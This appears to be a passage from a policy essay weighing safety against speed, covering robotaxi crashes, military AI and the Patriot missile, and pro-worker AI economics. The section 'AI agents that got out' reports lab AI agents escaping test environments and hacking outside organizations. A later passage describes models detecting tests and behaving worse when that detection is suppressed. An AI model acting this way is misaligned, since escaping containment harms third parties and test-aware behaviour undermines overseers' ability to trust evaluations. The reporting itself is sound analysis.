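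According to the suspension order of the California DMV (2023), the state's motor vehicle regulator, Cruise met with officials the next day and showed them a video that ended at the first stop, without mentioning the second movement. The officials learned of that movement from another agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 the regulator suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test cars without a driver. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) states both that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. It's impossible to say whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had shown the whole video at that meeting.

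Cruise lost its leaders and about a quarter of its staff, according to Associated Press' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024). It was resuming operations when GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) reported that GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise by then. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* reported that GM had once hoped Cruise would bring in $50 billion a year in revenue.

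GM (2024) cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand as its reasons, and did not mention the accident. It expected to save over $1 billion a year. The accident can't be the whole explanation, because Cruise was losing money anyway. But it delayed Cruise by more than a year while its main competitor was expanding, which made both of GM's stated problems worse.

That competitor was Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It had just borrowed $5 billion to help pay for them. It offered rides in 15 American metropolitan areas and planned to offer them in ten countries (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In California alone, Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026,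 though its cars drove nearly half of their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Waymo's safety record is also good. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure is based on about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo did the comparison itself, but it used legally required crash reports and published its method.

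An independent check of earlier data was somewhat less favorable but still found a large difference. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It includes only crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in all reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars had driven little, their rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

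The study found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars but could not calculate a crash rate, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo published its mileage. Waymo, which looked safer, won, but nobody can show from these data how much safer it was. Waymo has kept growing even though its cars have been in roughly 180 crashes with injuries, many of them presumably other drivers' fault. A company can evidently survive accidents if regulators and customers can see how rare they are.

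The United States lost very little competitiveness when Cruise closed, because the closure left more of the market to Waymo, another American company. A federal ban on all driverless cars after the San Francisco accident would have stopped Waymo too, and could have given foreign companies time to catch up.

In China, a Xiaomi car crashed in assisted-driving mode in March 2025 and killed three people. Beijing warned carmakers that it would enforce safety rules more strictly. A mandatory standard for driver assistance takes effect in January 2027, and rules for vehicles with greater autonomy follow in July. The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the July rules require these vehicles to match the safety of human drivers and let people override the system.

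Chinese drivers kept buying cars with the technology after the crash. By mid-2026, 70% of new passenger cars had some form of driver assistance, as Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reported, and more than 30% could follow a planned route with the driver supervising. Three months after the crash, Xiaomi took 289,000 orders for its next model within an hour of putting it on sale. The government issued the standard about six months before it takes effect, and carmakers could keep selling in the meantime. They lost much less than Japan's utilities, whose reactors stood idle awaiting new safety reviews.

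### The lives lost by waiting

Waiting until a technology is nearly perfect could prevent many accidents, but people would continue to suffer from whatever it might have replaced. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated this harm for self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good*. They compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release would save more lives over 15 years under nearly all the conditions they considered, and over the long term under all of them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* puts the difference over 30 years at hundreds of thousands of lives.

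More caution does not always make a country safer. The best argument for this is that delaying driverless cars could allow many deaths that the cars would have prevented. Each of those deaths gets far less attention than a crash involving a driverless car. But an early accident may lead a government to ban the cars, and the ban could lead to more deaths than early release had prevented.

A simple example shows how much a ban might matter. The United States had about 35,200 road deaths in 2015. Suppose that self-driving cars could replace all human drivers immediately (in reality they couldn't), and that they would be 10% safer than human drivers at first and 90% safer after 15 years.

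1. Releasing the cars at once saves 3,520 lives a year, or 52,800 over the 15 years. A country that waits saves none in that time.
2. Once the cars are 90% safer, they save 31,680 lives a year.
3. If a backlash against the early cars delays the 90% safer ones by *t* years, the delay costs 31,680 × *t* lives.
4. The two are equal when *t* is about 1.7, so a delay of 20 months cancels everything that early release had gained.

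The delay could easily be shorter than that, and the cars would probably improve faster on the road. If early release brought the 90% safer cars forward by two years, it would be the better choice even after a 20-month backlash. The outcome depends a good deal on whether a regulator can stop one unsafe company, as California did, without stopping every company.

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then expanded city by city. It began to expand quickly before its cars were perfect, but by then they were already far more than 10% safer than human drivers.

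Kalra and Groves could make their comparison because researchers know how often human drivers kill people and because a single car crash kills only a few. A hospital can likewise compare the errors of an AI system that reads medical scans with those of its doctors, so their reasoning applies well there. It applies less well to an agent that might damage thousands of companies in a day, since one failure could do more harm than the good from years of use.

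### AI agents that got out

During the summer of 2026, AI agents at several leading laboratories escaped their closed test environments, reached the internet and broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached the model-sharing website Hugging Face, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organizations. Hyams links to a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had also hacked three companies.

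Jackson expects some accidents like these no matter how careful companies are, but OpenAI may have had a chance to prevent its own. According to Basu, The New York Times reported in September that people inside the company had raised safety concerns months before the break-outs and that executives had dismissed them.

So far the companies have faced investigations and embarrassment more than lost business. In the United States, the main official response was the voluntary accord. In October, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the requests as the first test of how the EU enforces its AI rules. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

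The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but may not be able to in this case because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the law applies. People familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly.

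The effect on investors is mixed. Sam Altman said OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that the company was still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors had evidently not concluded that the break-outs would ruin either company, although a delayed listing can be costly for employees and early backers who want to sell their shares.

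Customers didn't leave in large numbers either, at least in Anthropic's case. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) that the company's revenue was $17 billion in that quarter, which began around the time of the disclosures. That was up about 47% from the second quarter, when revenue had grown 144%. A company can hardly keep growing that fast, so the slowdown is weak evidence that customers were worried. If revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter, the largest possible European fine would be about $2 billion, a tenth of what the MAX grounding cost Boeing.

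The reaction may have been mild partly because customers had no obviously safer alternative of similar quality. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had incidents, and MiniMax in China reported that its M4 model had escaped a test environment. Most customers also suffered no harm themselves. A breakout that destroyed their data would give them a much stronger reason to leave.

A Chinese company also might not have been able to take over if American ones had stopped to fix the problem. Hyams argues that China would slow down too, because its companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and have learned much from American models through distillation (training a model on a stronger one's answers). Hyams sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails, and distillation can't be the only source of Chinese progress. Still, a company that depends on copying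 the leader would struggle to pull far ahead during a short pause.

### Holding back Claude Mythos

In April 2026, a few months before these disclosures, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but delayed its general release, saying the model was too good at hacking. It gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

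On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company's announcement, describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Most customers could therefore use nearly all of the new model's abilities, while requests for help with the most dangerous tasks went to the weaker one.

This is a fairly good example of safety work making a product possible. Without the safeguards, Anthropic would have had to choose between keeping the model from most customers and giving hackers a powerful tool. The public waited about two months, and the organizations with early access could use that time to repair their software. Two months is a large part of a six-to-nine-month lead, but Anthropic was already benefiting somewhat from the model, and its researchers could keep working on the next one.

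The example has limits. Anthropic decided for itself that the model was dangerous, and it may have had other reasons to wait, such as a shortage of computing power. The safeguards protect against people who misuse the model but do little to keep an agent inside a test environment, so a company could have good safeguards for its customers and still have an agent break out in its own laboratory.

### When an accident costs a country its position

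A country loses most from an accident when the company at fault is its only strong competitor. Boeing was the only American maker of large airliners, so nearly every order it lost to Airbus left the United States. Cruise, by contrast, had an American rival ready to take its place. The United States has several leading AI developers. If one had a serious accident and the others could credibly show that they would avoid a similar one, most of its customers would probably move to another American company. A smaller country with one national champion, such as France with Mistral, lacks this protection.

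This protection would disappear if people blamed the technology as a whole. People are at least as likely to misunderstand an AI accident as a nuclear one, because even developers often can't explain why a model did what it did. The companies also train their models in similar ways, so a fault in one may well exist in the others. Voters in democracies might then demand a halt to all AI development, while governments that care less about public opinion continue. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, countries with such governments gained ground in nuclear power, which is the opposite of what one would expect if safety decided who leads.

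A safer foreign rival can benefit from an accident only if it has a close substitute to sell, enough capacity to supply it and a reputation that the accident doesn't damage. Airbus had the substitute and the reputation but lacked the capacity. AI customers can switch much faster than airlines, sometimes by changing a few lines of code, although a company that gained millions of customers overnight might run short of chips. Chinese developers already have cheap substitutes that anyone can download, but the main thing they lack is published evidence that their models would not fail in the same way.

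These cases also suggest that governments can limit the damage from an accident by preparing for it. California could stop Cruise and let Waymo continue because it had issued each company its own permits. To do the same for AI, a regulator would need to know which models share a fault, how widely companies use them and how often they fail. Otherwise it would have to choose between leaving a dangerous system in use and shutting down safe ones along with it.

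## Whether armed forces gain more from speed or reliability

Armed forces can lose more from delay than most companies can, because an enemy may attack before a new weapon is ready. They can also lose more from failure, because an unreliable weapon may kill the people using it. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that delay was the greater danger.

### The memo of January 9

In an AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins". He told officials to treat adoption rates and cycle time (how long it takes to build, use and improve a system) as decisive. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the extent to which an AI system pursues the goals people intend.

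Under the resulting orders, AI suppliers must make their newest models deployable within 30 days of public release. Units must try AI in the field, report back within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in law.

Hegseth also wants to eliminate "blockers" in testing and certification, contracting, hiring and approvals to run software on military networks. This could mean fewer tests or just faster ones, but the memo groups testing with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests he considers at least some testing an obstacle. Officials must measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. The memo doesn't require them to count failures, although a system that fails often should help missions less.

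Speed matters most when an enemy can learn to defeat a weapon. Suppose, for illustration, that the enemy takes three months to find a countermeasure to each version of a drone, and that the drone is then useless until its next update. One force updates its drones in two weeks, but they hit their targets only 60% of the time. It has a working version for 3 months out of every 3.5, so 51% of its attacks succeed over a long war. A more careful force reaches 90% but needs six months for each update. It has a working version for only 3 months out of every 9, so 30% of its attacks succeed. The careful force does better only if the enemy takes more than ten and a half months to find each countermeasure.

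The example assumes that a failed attack wastes a drone and does no other harm. That is often true of cheap drones, but a missile battery surrounded by friendly aircraft could shoot one down by mistake.

### Drones in Ukraine and targets in Iran

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have competed to adapt quickly. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes how both jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Some units now control drones through fiber-optic cables instead. Others add AI guidance. If the link fails, this keeps the drone flying towards the target its pilot chose. One Ukrainian company sells such guidance for $300 per drone. According to a 2025 report that Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

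If a drone costs $500 without the guidance and succeeds 15% of the time, each success costs about $3,300. If the guidance raises the price to $800 and the success rate to 75%, each success costs about $1,070. A quarter of the drones still fail and the strikes remain imprecise, but waiting for a better system would be foolish.

American companies' experience in Ukraine also supports Hegseth's claim that forces learn by fielding systems. Expensive American drones struggled there at first, and Ukrainian fighters criticized them. Some companies then developed and tested their systems on the battlefield and designed them for mass production. Drones from companies owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, have flown thousands of missions.

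However, the guidance succeeded because it made drones more reliable under jamming, so it hardly shows that speed matters more than reliability. The technology was also fairly narrow. American weapons had used similar ideas for decades, and every drone still needed at least one human pilot. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in 2025 that AI was used "virtually everywhere" but that people had to remember it could make mistakes.

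The United States used AI to speed up targeting in its war with Iran, which began in early 2026. Its Maven system finds possible targets in images and other data. An official told Steckler's sources that image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. They could process targets much faster than they struck them, so even faster processing would probably have added little. Steckler also finds that the United States struggled to achieve favorable strategic results through the bombing.

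### Scharre's warning about unsafe weapons

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, warned in Foreign Affairs in 2019 that a country that rushed unsafe AI into use would endanger itself as much as its opponents, and that this was a greater danger to each country than falling behind.

Militaries want dependable weapons, but Scharre (2021) argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that officers may accept a high risk while developing a weapon they think they need, because armed forces are used to accidents. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents unrelated to combat killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces.

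Scharre's best example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. Skipping the tests led to those deaths, but the military still kept the aircraft.

A slow bureaucracy can still take such shortcuts. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet took 25 years to go from first idea to operational use. In a program that long, halving a year of tests would save only 2% of the time. Testing could be a much larger share of the delay for software that changes every month, which is the kind Hegseth mostly had in mind.

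Scharre has since become more worried about the military moving too slowly. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), he approves of the memo's focus on speed and says the department must adopt AI faster. He adds that the United States no longer has the kind of technological lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth aircraft. But he says bureaucracy, slow purchasing and resistance to change hold the military back, not ethics or safety policies. If he is right, Hegseth could gain most of the speed he wants without reducing testing.

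Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernize its testing and warns that deep cuts to that testing could discourage soldiers from using AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that lowering safety standards for military AI would harm American security, because defense systems have to meet established assurance standards.

### The Patriot missile in 2003

The Patriot air defense system shows how a few errors can limit the use of a weapon that otherwise works. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system as an Army psychologist. Patriot can run in a semi-automatic mode, where a person must approve each shot, or an automatic mode, where it fires unless someone stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly planes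 to hit.

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two. The system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Commanders then put their launchers on standby to give themselves a second look before firing but left the system in automatic mode, a precaution that contributed to the next accident.

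1. Electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them.
3. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target, found no missile there and homed in on a US Navy F-18. The pilot died.

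In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Trench Art's account of the clash quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who found that many allied pilots considered Patriot a greater threat than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile.

After the F-18 loss, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to ask permission first. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

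Yet the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a "substantial success" at its main job, missile defense. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas, almost certainly destroyed all of them, and prevented any damage. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions during the same month, and Patriot shot down two friendly planes, or about one per 20,500 missions. Because there were so many friendly flights and only nine enemy missiles, even this low rate meant that two of Patriot's 11 targets were friendly.

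This is why a very low error rate may not be low enough. To keep friendly aircraft below 1% of its targets in those conditions, Patriot would have had to be about 22 times as reliable, making only one such mistake in about 450,000 flights. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the same error rate would have been easier to accept, because friendly planes would have made up only about 0.2% of the targets. Reliability therefore depends on where a force uses a weapon as well as on the weapon itself.

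Patriot was not a rushed system, though, as it had been in service since 1984. Hawley had warned in 1992 about relying on its automatic mode, and operational tests later produced some of the same kinds of incident. The Army nonetheless reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews after the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. More testing would have helped little if the Army ignored the results, so this case supports Scharre's concern for reliability better than his concern about haste.

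Switching off the automation would not have been safe either. Hawley thinks people could not keep up with a large missile attack, and that crews who trust a system too little can also cause it to fail. A unit needs to know when to trust its system and when to intervene, which takes experience with that system. This makes the 30-day rule for new AI models harder to follow safely, because a crew may have to learn a new set of system errors after every update.

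### Why trust may limit military AI

Scharre considers the loss of trust in Patriot even worse than the accidents. That claim seems too strong for the 2003 war, in which the accidents killed three people and apparently nobody died because of the later restrictions. But it would have been true if Iraq had kept firing missiles at troops that Patriot could no longer protect.

CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) predicts that trust will become the main limit on military AI as models get more capable. Armed forces could gain a lot by letting a capable system see more data or act on its own, but only if they believe it will do what they intend. *Off Target* gives the example of a system that has learned to aim at the wrong targets, which would hit them more often if it were made more capable.

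Testing may not reveal this problem. In one experiment, an AI agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the right-hand end, because it had learned to go there rather than to look for the coin. War is especially likely to produce unfamiliar conditions, partly because the enemy creates them on purpose. Steckler recounts that US Marines fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. China is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data.

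Some models also behave differently when they detect a possible test. In some alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, flagged in over 80% of cases that it might be being tested, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. It behaved worse when researchers suppressed the parts of the model linked to detecting tests. Good test results alone may therefore not justify a commander's trust.

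A mistake could also start or widen a war. Scharre compares this to the "flash crashes" that occur when automated traders react to one another in milliseconds. Stock market regulators can impose circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, but nobody can impose them on rival armies. Faster weapons could help a country win more battles and still leave it worse off if they drew it into a war that neither side wanted.

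### How armed forces differ from civilian buyers

Most armed forces fight rarely, and Scharre thinks the lack of regular feedback makes them slow to adapt. Exercises can help, but the opposing team may not behave like a real enemy. Steckler notes that the self-driving taxi company Waymo has over 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, while no comparable data exist for autonomous weapons in unfamiliar war zones.

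Even real accidents can be hard to learn from. Friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait in March 2026. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported days later that many people suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot, but that anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter plane. The two explanations would have very different implications for automation. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that another American aircraft brought down a US F-16 that December. People have always made such mistakes, so the proper standard for an automated weapon is whether it makes fewer of them. Armed forces seldom publish the figures needed to compare.

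The public also sees little of the testing. *As Pentagon Races to Deploy AI* (2026) reports that 30 AI-controlled boats stopped in the water during a Navy test in May 2025 after rejecting their inputs. That August, a counter-drone system from the same company, Anduril, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril called the reports "a small handful of alleged setbacks". Tests are meant to find faults, and two failures are weak evidence of how the systems usually perform. But without the full results, Congress and allied governments can't tell whether problems are becoming rarer.

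The military also can't always catch up later. Steckler expects a major war to remove many political and bureaucratic obstacles to AI, but not to relieve the shortage of factories or of parts made outside China. Forces would also need new training and ways of supplying their units. The US Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test, so it is hard to be confident that it could reorganize around autonomous drones during a war.

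Armed forces have good reason to begin safety work early. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, finds that the technology is advancing faster than the testing, training and rules that soldiers need before they can trust it. He recommends quicker feedback between soldiers and suppliers, which is close to what Hegseth ordered, and testing the AI in battlefield conditions that its training did not cover. A force that puts off this work until a war starts might have thousands of drones that its commanders are afraid to use.

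Like other buyers, armed forces mostly pay for safety that protects them. Military demand could therefore make AI systems less likely to cause friendly fire and more resistant to jamming, without doing much to protect foreign civilians or prevent an accidental war.

### Anthropic, the new command and human control

The memo also required new AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". The Pentagon soon clashed with Anthropic over this, because it wanted to use Claude without the company's restrictions. Dario Amodei objected to Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that would choose on their own whom to kill. Claude was already part of Maven, so Anthropic was not refusing all military work.

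*Off Target* attributes the dispute partly to different views about how reliable models like Claude are. If Claude isn't dependable enough to choose targets, a limit on that use resembles a manufacturer's warning not to exceed a safe load. But to a commander, a model that might refuse a lawful order in battle is also unreliable. The objection to surveillance was about civil liberties more than reliability, so better testing alone can't settle the dispute.

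On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). He promised to spread autonomous and robotic systems in "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (quoted in Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*). The Pentagon wants the command to start by October 2027 but needs approval from Congress. Two months after the announcement, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

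A single command could improve reliability if it collected reports of failures from all the services and kept operators in their jobs long enough to become experts. Hawley complained that the Army reassigned Patriot crews before they could develop that expertise. The command could also become another organization that officials judge mainly by how many systems it deploys.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Thorbecke quotes him as saying something narrower, that AI should "not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". That would leave both countries free to automate smaller actions, and nobody has said which actions count as major. In its official account,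 China said that AI should remain "always under human control" but did not mention weapons.

Even the broader promise might change little. People were at the controls in both Patriot shootdowns, and Hawley says the military's requirement for human control has often meant little more than "having a warm body" at the console. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons also leaves out systems such as Maven that only recommend targets. If 100 officers working eight-hour shifts divided 5,000 recommended targets a day among themselves, they would have less than ten minutes for each one, compared with a full shift at the old rate of 100 a day.

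## Whether policies that complement workers strengthen a country

Hardly anyone in this debate would oppose Vance's promise of a "pro-worker growth path," but people disagree about how to keep it. Vance wanted light regulation and fast growth. Supporters of human-complementary policy expect companies to build too much AI that replaces people, and they want governments to push for AI that helps workers do more.

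Policies that complement workers could strengthen a country by raising productivity, by giving it a workforce with the skills to spread AI, or by reducing public resistance to AI and its data centers. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) makes the fullest argument for such policies, but it is mostly about wages and inequality rather than rivalry between countries. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, however, cited the paper when he testified to a Senate subcommittee about how the United States can keep its edge in AI (MIT Stone Center, *Testimony from Mark Muro*, 2026).

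### What makes a technology pro-worker

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Workers earn good pay for their expertise only if employers need it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards need at most three days of training and earn about $40,000 a year, while controllers train for years and earn about $145,000. An AI tool that let anyone direct air traffic would make flying cheaper but lower controllers' pay.

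They divide technologies into five types, which they mostly illustrate with electrical work.

| Type of technology | Example | Effect on workers' expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting: speeds up workers' existing tasks | Electric cable stripper | More useful, but extra output may lower prices | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting: improves existing machines | Lighter, faster cable stripper | More useful, but extra output may lower prices | Unclear |
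| Automating: takes over workers' tasks | Robot that installs cable | Loses value | No |
| Expertise-leveling: lets less-trained workers do experts' tasks | Blood oximeter | Newcomers gain, experts may lose | Unclear |
| New task-creating: requires new expertise | Fiber-optic networks | Gains value | Yes |

All five raise productivity, so a technology can fail this test and still be worth having. The economists do not oppose automation, but they think workers prosper only when new tasks appear fast enough to replace the automated ones. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. Since 1980, however, much of the new work has required a college education, which most of the factory and office workers displaced by machines did not have. Labor's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016.

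Some pro-worker AI is simple. A Chinese delivery platform added a tool that converts speech to text and back, so that couriers with impaired hearing could call customers. These couriers had received worse reviews than others, and the tool closed that gap. Their overall performance then surpassed that of other couriers, probably because they had more experience.

Other cases depend on how an employer uses the technology. One AI assistant guides custodial workers with disabilities through their tasks and checks the results. Amazon manages its delivery drivers through an app that can also fire them. The three economists guess that the two use much the same technology, which would make it hard for a government to favor one over the other by regulating AI models.

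### A repair shop with two kinds of AI

One of their hypothetical examples is an airline that can buy AI either to replace its mechanics' expertise or to extend it. To illustrate, suppose the airline has 100 mechanics who each earn $80,000 a year and together complete 10,000 repairs a year, worth $1,000 apiece. Either AI tool costs $1 million a year.

The automating tool gives such clear instructions that 40 people with little training can do all the repairs, at a wage of $50,000 each. Forty of the mechanics stay at that wage. The other 60 find jobs elsewhere that pay $60,000 and produce goods or services worth the same amount.

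The augmenting tool helps the mechanics diagnose difficult faults. All 100 stay, they complete 13,000 repairs, and their pay rises to $88,000.

| | Before AI | Automated | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output, minus the cost of the tool | $10.0 million | $12.6 million | $12.0 million |
| The 100 mechanics' earnings | $8.0 million | $5.6 million | $8.8 million |
| Left for the airline and its passengers | $2.0 million | $7.0 million | $3.2 million |

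Total output rises either way. In this case automation raises it slightly more, but only if more than 50 of the 60 displaced mechanics find new jobs. If only 40 do, output is $11.4 million, more than before AI but less than with the augmenting tool.

The airline and its passengers get their $7 million from automation even if none of the 60 workers ever works again. So the airline has good reason to choose automation whether or not that is best for the country.

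But augmentation does not guarantee anyone's job. If the airline needs only 10,000 repairs, 77 mechanics with the better tool can do them all, so the other 23 become redundant. Workers benefit from becoming more productive only if customers want enough of the extra output.

### Why companies might automate too much

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest other reasons why companies might choose automation even when helping workers would produce more. Workers whose knowledge is hard to replace can demand high pay, so managers may automate their jobs to keep more of the profit. The US also taxes hiring people more heavily than buying software to replace them. AI companies already know how to sell automation, and many of their researchers regard AGI as the field's highest goal. But Acemoglu and colleagues admit that their evidence for how much AI development goes into automation is anecdotal.

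The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made a related argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson thinks imitating people is a poor goal for AI, because a machine that does what workers do becomes a substitute for them. Workers then lose bargaining power, and wealth and political influence go to the machines' owners. The trap is that people without economic power may no longer be able to change the policies that took it from them. If AI instead depends on people working with it, they can insist on a share of the gains.

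Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation limits what a country can gain. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had plenty of pots and tunics but no modern medicine. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from doing new things. This part of the argument is weaker if AI can also invent, since a country could then automate research and get new products as well as cheaper old ones.

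To correct the bias they see, Acemoglu and colleagues make nine proposals:

1. Use public spending on health care and education to encourage AI that supports nurses and teachers. Government insurance programs paid 43% of America's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023.
2. Hire more AI experts into government.
3. Fund research on how people and AI can work well together.
4. Award some public money through competitions with prizes.
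5. Tax hiring and training at the same rate as equipment and software.
6. Enforce antitrust law more strictly against dominant AI companies.
7. Give workers a say in how employers use AI.
8. Give people more control over the use of their expertise to train AI.
9. Loosen licensing rules, so that a nurse practitioner with good AI tools could do more of a doctor's work.

Few of these would slow the development of frontier models. The eighth might, because developers would have to negotiate over or pay for some of their data. The ninth is deregulation, which the Trump administration might well support. Even so, Acemoglu told an audience at The Hamilton Project, which published the paper, that government alone could not redirect AI and that industry researchers would also need to change their priorities.

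AEI's *The Mirage of Pro-Worker AI via Public Policy* objects that nobody has clearly identified the market failure. Factories polluted too much because they did not pay for the damage, but it is less obvious what harm companies that automate are failing to pay for. One possibility, in the repair shop example, is the income and output lost while displaced mechanics look for work. But any layoff causes such losses, and a government could address them through unemployment insurance or retraining without judging which AI tools are good for workers. The tax bias is a better reason to act, because the government created it and can remove it without choosing technologies.

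### Does helping workers raise productivity?

Early studies found that AI assistance could make workers much more productive, including three from 2023 that the same three economists cited in an article for VoxEU.

| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 programmers built a web server, some with an AI assistant | Those with AI took 56% less time |
| Noy and Zhang | About 450 professionals did writing tasks, some with ChatGPT | 40% less time and 18% higher quality with AI |
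| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | A company gradually gave AI to about 5,000 customer service agents | 14% more problems solved per hour, and 34% more among novices |

The first two studies were randomized experiments on short tasks. The third followed people in their jobs, but the company did not choose at random who got the AI first. The least skilled writers and service agents gained the most, while the most experienced agents gained almost nothing. Under the economists' classification, such tools partly level expertise, which may hurt experts' pay.

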